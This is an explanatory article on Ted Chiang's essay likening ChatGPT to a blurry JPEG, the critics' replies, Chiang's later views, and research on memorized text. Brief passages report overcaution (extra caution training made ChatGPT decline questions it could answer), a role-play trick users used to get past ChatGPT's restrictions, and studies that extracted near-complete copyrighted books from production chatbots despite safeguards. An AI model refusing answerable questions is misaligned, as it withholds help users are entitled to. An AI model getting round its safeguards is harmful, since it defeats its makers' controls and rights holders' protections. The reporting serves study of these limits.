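# Ted Chiang's "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web"

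## What the essay argued in February 2023

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* is an essay by the American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, published in The New Yorker on 9 February 2023. It compares ChatGPT, then ten weeks old, to a photograph compressed so heavily that it keeps the overall picture but loses the fine detail, which software replaces with guesses. Chiang used this comparison to explain why the chatbot paraphrases and why it states falsehoods so fluently, and as a reason to doubt that it understands what it writes.

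Chiang, born in 1967, has won four Hugo and four Nebula awards, and the film *Arrival* (2016) is based on his "Story of Your Life". He also has a degree in computer science, and the author's note under the essay lists his occupation as freelance technical writer.

ChatGPT is a program that answers typed questions in conversation. The American company OpenAI released it online as a free trial on 30 November 2022, the date on its announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT* (2022). It had more than a million users within a week, according to AIwire's *OpenAI’s New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022).

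ChatGPT is built on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. The network's adjustable numbers are called parameters, and GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model mentioned in the essay, has 175 billion of them. In training, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. The training program compares these probabilities with the piece that comes next in the text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that piece more probable. After many repetitions, the parameters hold what the model has learned, and the model can run without the training text. To turn such a model into a chatbot, OpenAI had people write sample conversations, playing both user and assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative answers, and further training made the model more likely to produce the kind that ranked high.

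Training reduces a vast body of text to a set of numbers, which the model uses to produce text on request. This is something like file compression, a comparison Chiang introduces with the example of a photocopier.

### The copier that changed the numbers

In 2013 workers at a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house on a Xerox machine. The plan gave the areas of the three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13. The company called in the computer scientist David Kriesel. According to Chiang, the error arose because a modern copier scans the page, compresses the image and prints the resulting file.

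The two steps of compression are encoding a file into a more compact form and decoding it. Compression is lossless if the decoded file is identical to the original, and lossy if it is only an approximation because the encoder discarded some information. People use lossless methods for text and computer programs, where one wrong character can be disastrous, and lossy ones for pictures, sound and video, where small errors usually pass unnoticed. Heavier lossy compression produces noticeable errors called compression artifacts, such as the fuzz in a very small JPEG (the common lossy format for photographs) or the tinny sound of a low-bitrate MP3.

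The copier used JBIG2, a format for black-and-white pages. Printed pages repeat the same shapes, so software can save a lot of space by cutting the image into small patches, grouping those that look alike, and storing one patch from each group. When the copier prints the page, it uses that patch for every member of the group. If the software groups patches too loosely, it can put patches showing different numbers in the same group, and the copier then prints a sharp image of the wrong number.

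Chiang is interested in how sharp the copies were. Anyone who picked up a blurred printout would have seen that something was wrong, but the numbers in these copies were "readable but incorrect". Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* gives an even better example than the floor plan. In a table of costs, a 65 had turned into an 85, and someone noticed the error only because such tables normally run in ascending order.

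Kriesel's account and the essay agree on most points. A WorkCentre 7535 made the same substitutions every time, while a WorkCentre 7556 produced different wrong numbers on each of three runs. The BBC's *Confused Xerox copiers rewrite scanned documents, expert finds* reported that one room's stated size changed from 21.11 to 14.13, while Infopackets' *Flaw Results In Xerox Scanners Making Costly Errors* reported, as Chiang does, that all three rooms came out the same size. Kriesel recalls noticing the fault because a copy gave one room about 22 square metres and a much larger neighbour 14, so at least one bad copy must have carried two different labels. Chiang dates the repair to 2014, but Kriesel says the first patches came out on 22 August 2013, four weeks after the discovery, with others to follow in waves because the fault affected so many models.

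Chiang and Kriesel differ more over the cause. Chiang calls JBIG2 a lossy format, but the JPEG committee's *Overview of JBIG* confirms that it also has lossless modes. In the lossless variant, the software also saves an image of the differences between each patch and its representative, so it can restore every patch exactly. Xerox seems to have left out that correction, so Kriesel blames an eight-year-old bug in the company's software rather than the format. Xerox had first pointed to notices warning that the "normal" quality setting could swap characters and had recommended a higher setting, but Kriesel reproduced the fault there too.

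None of this weakens the essay much, since Chiang says outright that lossy compression was not in itself the problem. The German Federal Office for Information Security was stricter. Its rule, quoted in the PDF Association's *German TR RESISCAN bans lossy JBIG2 for legally significant content*, forbids pattern matching and substitution, as well as the variant that stores the corrections.

### A copy of the web on one server

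Chiang then asks readers to imagine that they are about to lose the internet forever and want to keep all the text on the web on a private server, which has only one per cent of the space needed. Lossless compression can't shrink the text enough. With practically unlimited computing power, though, they can write a program that finds even extremely subtle statistical regularities in the text and stores those instead, compressing it by a hundred to one so that it fits.

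Once the text is compressed this way, you can no longer search for an exact phrase, "because the words aren’t what’s being stored". So you add an interface that takes questions and returns the gist of what the server holds. Chiang writes that this sounds a lot like ChatGPT. The chatbot keeps much of the information on the web, as a JPEG keeps much of the information in a photograph, but anyone who wants an exact sequence will get only an approximation. Readers don't notice the approximation because it comes as grammatical prose, not as the blur they would see in a photograph.

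The hundred-to-one ratio belongs to Chiang's imaginary server. He gives no measured figure for ChatGPT, though his explanation of hallucinations relies rather heavily on the ratio. Hallucinations are fluent, plausible statements by a model that are false. Chiang classes them as compression artifacts like the copier's, which people can detect only by comparing them with the original, meaning the web or their own knowledge. He argues that if a program has to rebuild text after losing ninety-nine per cent of it, we should expect it to make up much of what it returns.

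OpenAI had admitted at launch that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", but it explained differently from Chiang why the problem was hard to fix. It blamed the training procedure. The reinforcement learning stage had no source of truth to check answers against, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Imitating human demonstrations also misled the model, because the best answer depends on what the model knows, not what the demonstrator knows. The two explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies, because Chiang attributes the errors to lost information, while OpenAI attributes some of them to how it rewarded answers.

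Chiang extends the comparison to a popular use of ChatGPT at the time, asking it to write about one subject in the style of another. An image program may restore a missing pixel by averaging the pixels around it, which is a form of interpolation. Chiang says ChatGPT does the same in "lexical space" when someone asks it to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence ("it becomes necessary for one to separate his garments from their mates"). He likens this to using a blur tool on paragraphs. This is the loosest part of the analogy. The average of two pixels is a definite number, but Chiang does not define the space in which the Declaration and the laundry are points, or what it would mean to lie between them.

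### Compression, understanding and long sums

Chiang recommends the comparison to compression as a corrective to the habit of treating chatbots as people. He then takes up a more favorable view of compression. Since 2006 the AI researcher Marcus Hutter has offered a cash prize for the best lossless compression of a fixed extract from Wikipedia, 100 megabytes at first and one gigabyte since 2020. The zip format reduces the gigabyte to about 300 megabytes. When Chiang wrote, the record was 115,352,938 bytes, and the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists a later one of 110,793,128 bytes, from September 2024. The later record is a ratio of about nine to one after years of specialist effort, which gives some idea of how harsh a limit of one per cent would be.

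Hutter's reason for paying is that good compression requires good prediction. The argument appears in the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, a page of questions and answers. Suppose that a model M gives a text X the probability P(X|M). A standard technique, arithmetic coding, can then store the text in about log₂(1/P(X|M)) bits. Since the decoder needs the model too, the full cost is

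total length = L(M) + log₂(1/P(X|M)),

where L(M) is the length of the model itself. A word to which the model gave a probability of one half costs one bit, and a word at one in 1,024 costs ten. Better guesses make shorter files, and better guesses are also what the training of a language model aims at. Hutter illustrates the link to understanding with a Wikipedia passage on markup languages from which twelve words are missing. A reader without English can restore almost none of them, a reader of English gets several, and an expert in the subject can supply nearly all.

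Chiang grants that the best way to compress text is to understand it. He describes a file of a million worked examples of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The best way to compress it is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator program, which could reproduce every answer in the file and solve any other problem of the same kind. Similarly, a program that included the law that force equals mass times acceleration could drop many words from Wikipedia's physics pages and restore them later. This is a large concession, because if the greatest compression comes from grasping the rules, being "only compression" can't by itself count against a system.

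He then asks whether *lossy* compression gives the same assurance. A model that has registered how often "supply is low" occurs near "prices rise" can give a sensible answer about shortages, and with enough such correlations it can answer many questions about economics. Does it then understand economics? Hutter's page answers the general question, "Lossless compression implies AI, but lossy compression doesn’t." But the Hutter Prize page also notes that anyone can make a lossy compressor lossless by adding a table of its errors. Chiang mentions inexact reconstruction as one reason models like ChatGPT cannot compete for the prize, but Hutter's main objection to large neural networks is their size, since the parameters count towards L(M) and may take up more room than the gigabyte they are supposed to compress.

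To settle the matter, Chiang returns to arithmetic, using GPT-3, which he describes as the model ChatGPT was built from. (OpenAI actually started from a later model in its GPT-3.5 series.) GPT-3 got nearly all two-digit sums right but only ten per cent of five-digit sums. Few of its correct answers could have been on the web. Its wrong answers suggested that it did not carry the 1, although the web is full of explanations of carrying. Chiang concludes that GPT-3 had not derived the principles of arithmetic and had only "a superficial approximation of the real thing".

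The figures are right. They come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), in which OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3 on 2,000 random problems of each type, gave it a few worked examples, and accepted only exact answers. It scored 100% on two-digit addition and 98.9% on two-digit subtraction. With three digits, it scored 80.2% on addition and 94.2% on subtraction. Scores on both fell to about 25% with four digits and between 9% and 10% with five. The researchers also searched the training data for the three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions, so memorization of those problems could explain very little of GPT-3's accuracy on them.

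The essay overstates GPT-3's failure to carry. The 2020 paper reports that GPT-3 *often* made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1. A program that never carried would get at most about 30% of three-digit additions right, because the units and the tens each produce a carry nearly half the time. GPT-3 got 80% right, so it was carrying, though unreliably. OpenAI's researchers thought the missed carries suggested that the model was "actually attempting to perform the relevant computation rather than memorizing a table". Chiang agrees that GPT-3 had not memorized a table, but he takes the same mistakes as proof that it was not doing the computation.

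Long sums have stayed difficult for models working unaided. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that accuracy on addition fell as the numbers got longer in every leading model tested, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Most of the errors came from misaligning the two numbers or from mishandling a borderline carry, where the digits in a column add up to 9 or 10. Together these accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors and roughly nine in ten of the other two models'. The borderline errors largely fitted a simple formula in which each such carry goes wrong independently with probability p, so a sum with n of them comes out right with probability (1−p)ⁿ. Following a procedure with occasional slips would produce that pattern, but a good enough approximation might too.

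Chiang also had to explain how a system so poor at school arithmetic could write passable college essays. He thinks ChatGPT seems to understand its material because it rephrases it, which is a simpler explanation than arithmetic being a special case. If ChatGPT were lossless, it would answer every question with a verbatim quotation from a web page, and we would consider it a slightly better search engine. Because it rephrases, it reminds us of a student who puts an idea in her own words, which we have learned to take as a sign of comprehension. With text, then, "lossy compression looks smarter than lossless compression". This argument explains why ChatGPT seems to understand whether or not it does, so the case that it doesn't still rests on its arithmetic errors.

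### Search, web pages and writing

Chiang uses the analogy to advise readers on using language models. He argues that before a model could replace a search engine, we would have to know that its makers had not fed it propaganda and conspiracy theories. Even then, its answers would be blurry. He finds the blurriness acceptable when the model restates information in other words, but not when it fabricates. He is not sure that it is technically possible to remove the fabrication and keep the restatement, and expects an answer "in the near future".

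Chiang thinks filling web pages with model-written text is useful mainly to content mills, companies that repackage what is already online, because the blur might help them avoid copyright infringement. For everyone else, he argues, it makes information harder to find. The more model-written text goes onto the web, "the more the Web becomes a blurrier version of itself".

The essay makes one time-specific prediction, about GPT-4, which OpenAI was then preparing and had said very little about. Chiang predicts that OpenAI's staff will do all they can to keep the output of ChatGPT and similar models out of the training text. If so, he writes, this would be "unintentional confirmation" that the comparison with lossy compression is useful, because repeatedly saving a JPEG loses more information each time, as making photocopies of photocopies once did.

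Chiang turns the same thought into a test of quality. If ChatGPT's output is not good enough to train GPT-4, perhaps it is not good enough for us either, and if a model ever writes text good enough to train new models, we can have more confidence in that text. He suspects that this would take a major breakthrough in technique. Once we see models "producing output that's as good as their input", he writes, "the analogy of lossy compression will no longer be applicable". The passage conflates two standards. One is whether a company is willing to train on a model's text, a decision that could have several motives. The other is how good the text is compared with the model's input. A model could meet one standard without meeting the other, so a reader checking whether Chiang's condition has been met has to decide which one he meant.

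The last part is about writing, and Chiang approaches it more as a short-story writer than as a technical writer. He grants that somebody will no doubt make art with ChatGPT, as artists have made Xerox art with photocopiers, but says few artists feel handicapped without a copier. His main concern is the suggestion that a model could supply the boilerplate and leave writers free for the creative part, because he thinks writers learn by writing the boilerplate. He argues that hours of choosing words and reordering sentences teach them how prose conveys meaning, and that students who never write the essays we have all read before will not acquire the skill to write something new.

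Chiang also rejects the idea that a model's output is much like a human first draft. He describes a first draft as "an original idea expressed poorly", and says the writer's dissatisfaction with the distance between what is on the page and what they wanted to say guides the rewriting. A model's text is an unoriginal idea expressed clearly, so anyone who starts from it lacks that guide. Chiang allows that an AI may one day write good prose based only on its own experience of the world, but he thinks that day is too far off to predict. Meanwhile, people are not losing access to the internet, so he closes by asking how much use a blurry JPEG is when they still have the original.

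### The claims that can be tested

Taken apart, the essay makes at least these claims that evidence could support or undermine:

- A language model stores regularities and not wording, so nobody can get exact passages of its training text back out of it.
- Hallucinations are compression artifacts: they come from information that training discarded, and they should make up a significant part of what a model writes.
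- It may be technically impossible to remove fabrication and keep paraphrase.
- When a model mixes a subject with a borrowed style, it is interpolating between existing texts.
- Statistical learning from text gives a model a superficial approximation of a subject and not its principles, as GPT-3's sums show.
- Chatbots seem to understand largely because they rephrase.
- Text from language models makes the web worse as a source, and training new models on such text degrades them, as resaving degrades a JPEG.
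- OpenAI made every effort to keep model-written text out of GPT-4's training data.
- A draft from a language model is a poor starting point for original writing, and students who skip the unoriginal essays do not learn to write.
- Models do not yet produce text as good as the text they learned from, and once they do, the analogy lapses.

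## How the essay spread, what critics replied and what Chiang wrote next

The essay spread quickly. On the day it appeared, the programmer Simon Willison linked to it on his weblog as a "brilliant analogy", and kottke.org, one of the oldest blogs on the web, called it "a fantastic piece". By 11 February the community site MetaFilter had a long thread about it. One member posted a paragraph agreeing with Chiang and then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. Another posted ChatGPT's account of the death of Theo van Gogh, which placed it a few months after the suicide of his brother Vincent and, in the next sentence, described it as a devastating loss for Vincent. The answer is fluent and wrong, like the examples in the essay, but it doesn't fit Chiang's compression analogy well, because ChatGPT had just stated that Vincent was already dead.

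On 13 February the South Korean newspaper The Asia Business Daily covered the essay in *SF Writer Ted Chang*. According to its headline, Chiang called ChatGPT a degraded copy of human knowledge, a broader claim than the one he had made about the web. In early March Chiang and Willison discussed chatbots on Forum, a call-in show on the San Francisco radio station KQED. Copies of the essay also appeared at universities, one on a University of Pittsburgh website and another among the readings for what looks like a course on law and AI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the psychologist Alison Gopnik both mentioned Chiang's work when Julien Crockett interviewed them about AI for the Los Angeles Review of Books. In *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, Crockett (2025) asked Chiang why scientists turn to him. Chiang attributed it mostly to coincidence and said Mitchell and Gopnik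 "might be outliers".

### Frozen concentrate

The theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow liked the essay but thought Chiang had picked the wrong kind of compression. In "Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate", posted on the blog *Computational Complexity* on 16 February 2023, he treats everything people have written as one random sample of what they could have written. He compares training, which removes the randomness, to removing the water from orange juice to make concentrate. When the model writes, it adds new randomness, like adding water back, and produces text that resembles the original without being identical to it.

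Fortnow states this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Such a program can sometimes be divided into two parts, a program p that describes a set of m strings including x, and a number that says which member of the set x is. Numbering m things takes log m bits (with logarithms to base 2), so an efficient division satisfies

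|p| + log m ≈ K(x),

where |p| is the length of p in bits. If the two sides match, p has captured all the pattern there is, and x is just a random element of the set.

A 100-bit string with exactly ten 1s, scattered without any pattern, is one of about 1.73 × 10¹³ strings with that many 1s, so a number of about 44 bits can identify it. The description of the whole set ("100 bits, ten of them 1s") is very short. Fortnow's ideal generator keeps that description, discards the 44 bits and draws a new member of the set for each request.

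On average the new string shares only one of its ten 1s with the original, so it is wrong in 18 places. A compressor with the same description could minimize errors by returning a hundred 0s, which is wrong in only ten places. But a hundred 0s is not in the set, and anyone who knew what the strings should look like would spot it at once, like the blur in a photograph. The redrawn string has more errors but looks genuine, as a hallucination does, so it explains a hallucination's sharpness better than a JPEG does.

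Fortnow gives the example of a Wikipedia article. Many different articles could explain the topic as well as the existing one, and ChatGPT only has to produce one of them. This works for wording, but facts are harder, because nothing else in an article determines its subject's date of birth. The date can go into the description p, which makes p longer, or into the part that the generator redraws, and the total is about the same either way. The formula doesn't tell us how to let the model redraw the wording, which gives a paraphrase, without also letting it redraw the date, which gives a falsehood. Fortnow attributes the mistakes to practical limits, since no algorithm can find the ideal p in general and a usable one also has to run in reasonable time.

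The first reader to comment under the post defended Chiang. The reader argued that ChatGPT does try to recreate an original, if we take the original to be the knowledge and grammar in the training text, as everyone had meant, rather than the exact bytes, and set a low enough standard for accuracy. That seems a fair reading of the essay, but it leaves the analogy rather vague, because lossy compression needs some measure of error and neither Chiang nor the reader gave one for knowledge. The reader claimed only that the analogy was not wrong, without promising that it would be useful.

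### Useful errors

Kyunghyun Cho, a machine-learning researcher, came closer to a definition. Cho, in *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, was replying to a colleague, Delip Rao, who did not buy the comparison. Cho asks what compression does to a whole distribution, meaning the probabilities of all possible pictures or texts. For JPEG he writes

p_compressed(x′) = Σₓ p_JPEG(x′|x) p_true(x).

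Here p_true(x) is the probability of an original picture x, and p_JPEG(x′|x) is the probability that JPEG turns x into x′, which is nearly always 0 or 1. Because JPEG drops fine detail, many originals become the same x′, so there are fewer distinct pictures and their distribution takes fewer bits to describe. Training a language model also replaces the distribution of its training text with a more compact one that resembles it.

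The compressed distribution can differ from the original in two ways. It may lose things that were likely in the original, which researchers call mode collapse, or it may make things likely that were not there before. Cho calls the second change hallucination, and also puts it "at the heart of generalization". A JPEG that showed something unrelated to any original picture would be broken, but a language model would be useless if it could produce only sentences from its training text.

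On Cho's account, the invented citation and the good new sentence come from the same kind of mismatch, and calling the model lossy doesn't tell us which we will get. He thinks we should ask which ingredients of modern models make so much of their generalization desirable. This somewhat weakens the comparison in the essay's title, but not its arithmetic test, which was meant to show what sort of generalization GPT-3 had. Cho also admits that his definition says little about the bits needed for one particular text. A good match between distributions doesn't guarantee the right number when someone asks for the area of one room.

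### Lecturers and simulators

Kevin Murphy, who wrote standard textbooks on machine learning, tweeted that training a model to make its data as probable as possible "is exactly lossy compression". Yann Le Du answered both Murphy and Chiang in *ChatGPT is not just lossy compression*, published in Better Programming. He argued that if extracting a law from data counts as lossy compression, then so does physics, and perhaps all of mathematics. An engineer can learn very little about any one thing from a comparison that broad. Le Du also noticed that the copier story depends on matching patches, which JPEG, the format in Chiang's title, doesn't do.

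Some of his other objections are weaker. He says users can hold a conversation with a model and not with a compressed file, but Chiang had already given his imaginary server an interface for questions. He also says a decoder always returns the same file, while a chatbot's answers vary. Much of that variation comes from picking words at random according to the model's probabilities, and always picking the likeliest word would remove most of it.

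Le Du proposed a lecturer as a better analogy. A professor reads widely and gives the class a shorter version, with some insights and some mistakes. Under this analogy, Chiang's closing question becomes why anyone needs a teacher when the library is open. A student can also ask the professor to go back to the books, and Le Du saw no reason why a model couldn't do the same by looking up documents while it answers, which is now called retrieval. Chiang was not persuaded. He told Crockett that "putting reliable tools under the control of an unreliable program" does not make the program reliable. That is true, but a program, like a lecturer, can be useful without being perfectly reliable.

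The software engineer Domenic Denicola thought that only another analogy could beat an analogy, and took one from "Simulators", an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus. The essay describes a language model as a simulator, something like a physics engine for text. The prompt sets the initial conditions, and the characters in the text, including the polite assistant ChatGPT, are simulated entities that exist only while the model is producing text.

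Denicola's analogy explains behavior that Chiang's compression analogy doesn't. Users could get past ChatGPT's restrictions by telling it to play a different character. He also reports that the assistant failed simple word problems but got the right answer when asked to play a college algebra teacher. If a model were only a blurry picture of the web, it would be odd for its answers to improve when a user gave it a different role. But the simulation analogy doesn't explain much about whether a model gets facts right. A simulated scholar can cite a real paper or an imaginary one, so we would still want to know what the model had retained from its training.

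Denicola also attacks the word "just". He writes that saying a model is just predicting text is like saying that people in conversation are just moving their muscles in ways that maximize their expected number of offspring. The aim of a training process poorly describes what it produces. He also suggests that the most efficient way to predict conscious beings might be to simulate conscious ones, although he guesses that this would need more than text.

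### Compression as a way of forming representations

Philosophers have taken up the essay as well. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether these systems work from internal representations or only from an enormous memorized table of inputs and outputs. For Yetman an internal state represents some feature if it meets four conditions:

- it carries information about the feature;
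- the system can use that information;
- using it supports behavior that holds up when circumstances change a little;
- the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behavior.

A map of Toronto does this for someone finding their way around the city. The same map used to mop up milk does not.

"Carries information" has its technical meaning here. The mutual information between a state X and a feature Y is I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. The first condition is met if the mutual information is greater than zero. Almost everything correlates with something, so this condition is easy to meet, and the other three are more restrictive.

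One of Yetman's examples is a 2022 experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick. They gave a language model sixty numerical color codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then tested it on codes from another part. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time, against 13% when the researchers scrambled the pairs at random. They then rotated the whole color space, so that every code had a new name but the distances between colors stayed the same, and the model scored 36%. A model that had only memorized the usual pairs should have done much worse after the rotation, so it had probably picked up something about how colors are arranged. Its grasp of that arrangement was limited, since the right name was still missing from its top three guesses almost two-thirds of the time.

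Yetman considers an objection drawn from Chiang, that perhaps models merely compress text and have no representations. Yetman agrees that models compress text but denies that this rules out representations. A model may acquire them by reducing text to a shorter form that is useful for prediction, and some theories of human cognition describe something similar. Yetman overstates the link between prediction and compression a little, because lowering prediction error shortens the part of Hutter's total that encodes the text but not the part that encodes the model. The reply is compatible with most of what Chiang wrote about compression. It undermines only the inference that there is nothing much inside a model because it compresses text, and Yetman leaves open whether having representations amounts to understanding.

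### Chiang after 2023

Chiang was still defending the comparison in January 2025. When Crockett asked about it, he said that language models "give a low-resolution version of the internet", and that using one was like asking someone who had read the answer without really understanding it. He left out most of the details of the 2023 analogy, including the server and the interpolated pixels. In an interview with TIME, he had also objected to the word "hallucination" because it implies a mind with sensory experiences. He prefers "confabulation", which is what people do when they unknowingly invent something to cover a gap in their memory. That word fits the compression analogy better, because compression also leaves gaps.

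His conclusions had hardened by 2025, though. In the essay he was unsure whether anyone could stop models from fabricating while keeping their ability to paraphrase. Now he saw no good evidence that they would become reliable, and said that they "don’t become capable of actual reasoning" with more data and computing power, apparently because of their architecture. That claim has aged badly. The philosopher Henry Shevlin (2026), in *Contra Chiang on machine consciousness*, points out that anyone who relied too heavily on the blurry JPEG analogy would have been poorly placed to expect reasoning models, gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad or new mathematical proofs. Shevlin credits Chiang with foreseeing the flood of machine-written junk, but considers his prediction about training data mistaken.

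Much of Chiang's later work uses other comparisons. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, Chiang (2024) defines art as the result of many choices. A ten-thousand-word story takes something like ten thousand choices, while a hundred-word prompt contains about a hundred. The program has to supply the rest, either by averaging what other writers have done, which is bland, or by imitating one of them, which is derivative. The averaging recalls the "blur" tool for paragraphs, but Chiang's complaint is now that the program expands a small input into a much larger output.

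Counting the words in a prompt misses the choices a user makes by rejecting images. In Chiang's own example, the film director Bennett Miller generated more than a hundred thousand images with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 to arrive at twenty for an exhibition, rejecting roughly five thousand for each one he kept. Chiang accepts that someone who works this way can deserve to be called an artist, but he argues that companies have little reason to build tools for people like Miller, because what they sell is large results for little effort. That may well be right, but it is an argument about the market, and a weaker claim than the essay's title, which Chiang did not choose, suggests.

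Chiang also argues in the same essay that using language requires an intention to communicate. He says ChatGPT can produce the words "I am happy to see you", but has no more intention to communicate than a phone's auto-complete does. He also judges rewording more harshly than he did in 2023. He imagines a student who hands in a five-page quotation as her paper, and says that rewording it until nobody could identify the source would not fundamentally change what she had done.

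Chiang took this further in an interview with the Schaufler Lab in Dresden, which Erickson (2025) published that June in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*. He asks us to imagine a kiosk where people type in an idea for a book. Behind it, a librarian finds the closest match in a vast library, changes all the proper nouns and hands the book over. The customer is a plagiarist, perhaps without knowing it. This analogy is almost the reverse of the JPEG one, because the librarian has every book word for word, while the server in the earlier essay stored no exact text. Chiang concedes that real models may not return anything so close to an original, but says the ethics are the same.

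Chiang accepted some uses of AI. He would let writers use a model for prompts, much as Philip K. Dick threw coins and consulted the I Ching to plot *The Man in the High Castle*. He also liked a physicist's suggestion that machine learning could, like the electron microscope, help scientists see patterns they would otherwise miss. His views about students have barely changed since 2023. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art*, a conversation from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities that followed a talk in March 2025, he says "Your job is not to turn in completed assignments" but to learn how to think.

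Chiang also discusses the politics of AI in *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype* (Charlie Jane Anders, 2026), an interview published on 30 October. He finds it useful to see AI as a political project, an idea he takes from the writer Ali Alkhatib. He finds it easy to see how AI helps capital against labor and very hard to see how it could help labor against capital.

### Caesar, Genghis Khan and Microsoft Word

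In June 2026 The Atlantic published another of Chiang's essays, which also spread quickly. By 5 June Toohey (2026) had summarized it on Boing Boing in *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*. On 17 July, the day the World Artificial Intelligence Conference opened in Shanghai, 大湾区评论 (2026) published an abridged Chinese translation titled *把AI当人看，和把Word文档当人看，没有本质区别* (roughly, "Treating AI as a person is no different from treating a Word document as one").

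In *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious*, Chiang argues that a chatbot is a fictional character. If a language model writes a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, nobody will think it has created two conscious men. If it writes one between a helpful chatbot and a user, only the names have changed, so these characters are fictional too. Chiang then supposes that the model stops at each of the user's turns and a real person types those lines. She may feel that somebody is there, but the chatbot is still as fictional as Caesar. This is very close to Denicola's picture of a simulator and its characters, which Denicola had used to suggest that the characters might one day be conscious.

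Chiang compares being open to consciousness in language models with being open to it in every Microsoft Word document that contains a conversation. Rob Wiblin replies in 80,000 Hours' *Ted Chiang is wildly overconfident about AI consciousness* that a model does a great deal of computing and a saved document does none. He adds that an actor playing Caesar doesn't feel what Caesar felt but does feel something, and that the same could be true of whatever is playing the chatbot. Shevlin objects to describing these systems as mere "sentence continuation", arguing that a baby can be both a collection of proteins and a young Englishman.

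Several critics share Chiang's doubts about present systems but reject his certainty. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Consciousness*, and the LessWrong post *Somewhat contra Ted Chiang on AI consciousness* both guess that current AIs are not conscious. The LessWrong post finds the role-play picture extremely useful but denies that it proves anything about consciousness. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Don't dethrone consciousness* objects that the essay relies on denying that models are intelligent as well as that they are conscious. Denying that they are intelligent has become much harder to defend.

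Chiang and Wiblin both think that a chatbot's statements about its feelings are close to worthless as evidence, because a model with no experiences could produce the same words. Chiang says that no video of astronauts orbiting Alpha Centauri could convince him it was real unless he had first seen astronauts reach Mars and the moons of Jupiter. He wants a similar series of earlier steps, beginning with a body, before he takes seriously a claim that a program is conscious. Wiblin replies that we know enough about space travel to rule out the video, but nobody knows how experience arises.

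## Tests of the claims about stored text and false answers

Chiang's imaginary server can never return an exact quotation, because it doesn't store the words, and he thought the same was true of ChatGPT. Researchers have since tested this claim on real models and found it wrong for some books but nearly right for most.

Any two English texts share short phrases, so a test for stored text has to look for long matches. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) puts the usual minimum at 50 tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes), or about 37 words of English. If a model gave each correct token a probability of 90%, which would be remarkable for a novel it had never seen, it would still get 50 in a row right only about once in 200 tries (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%). A match of that length therefore almost always means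 that the model's parameters hold the passage in some form.

### Whole books, and hardly a page

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models that anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*. The researchers got it to write out all 304 pages of *Harry Potter*. The copy scored 0.992 on a measure of similarity where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting.

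The same model had memorized much more of some books than of others. The researchers counted how much of each book lay in 50-token passages that the model would reproduce at least once in a thousand tries. The figure was about 96% for *Harry Potter*, 49% for *The Alchemist*, 12.5% for Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and under 0.4% for *Sandman Slim*, whose author was suing Meta. For two other companies' models of about the same size, the figures for *The Alchemist* were only 4% and 6%. Across random passages from all of Books3, Llama's rate was about 0.6%, but an author can learn almost nothing about her own book from that rate. Repetition on the web probably explains some of the variation. The seven largest models had all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, and both contain famous quotations that many websites copy.

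Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting books, but these don't always work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract thirteen books from four chatbots in August and September 2025, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. The settings differed, so these figures are not a ranking. Claude also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the other attempts recovered a tenth of the book or less, and the researchers failed to extract one romance novel, *The Duchess War*, from any of the four chatbots.

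Some reports overstate memorization. Cooper criticized *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper that reported models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book after some extra training. That figure counts any match of five consecutive words, pooled across generated text roughly a hundred times as long as the book. By that rule, "two cups on the table" can count as memorized. Cooper accepts the paper's separate finding that models reproduced unbroken passages hundreds of words long. Cooper made the criticism public after people involved in copyright suits, or considering them, asked about using the paper as evidence.

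So Chiang was wrong to say that nobody will ever get an exact match. But the results don't refute the broader idea of compression. If a passage appears thousands of times in the training text, storing it once improves thousands of predictions, so a program with limited space can predict better by keeping that passage whole and discarding others.

### How much fits in a parameter

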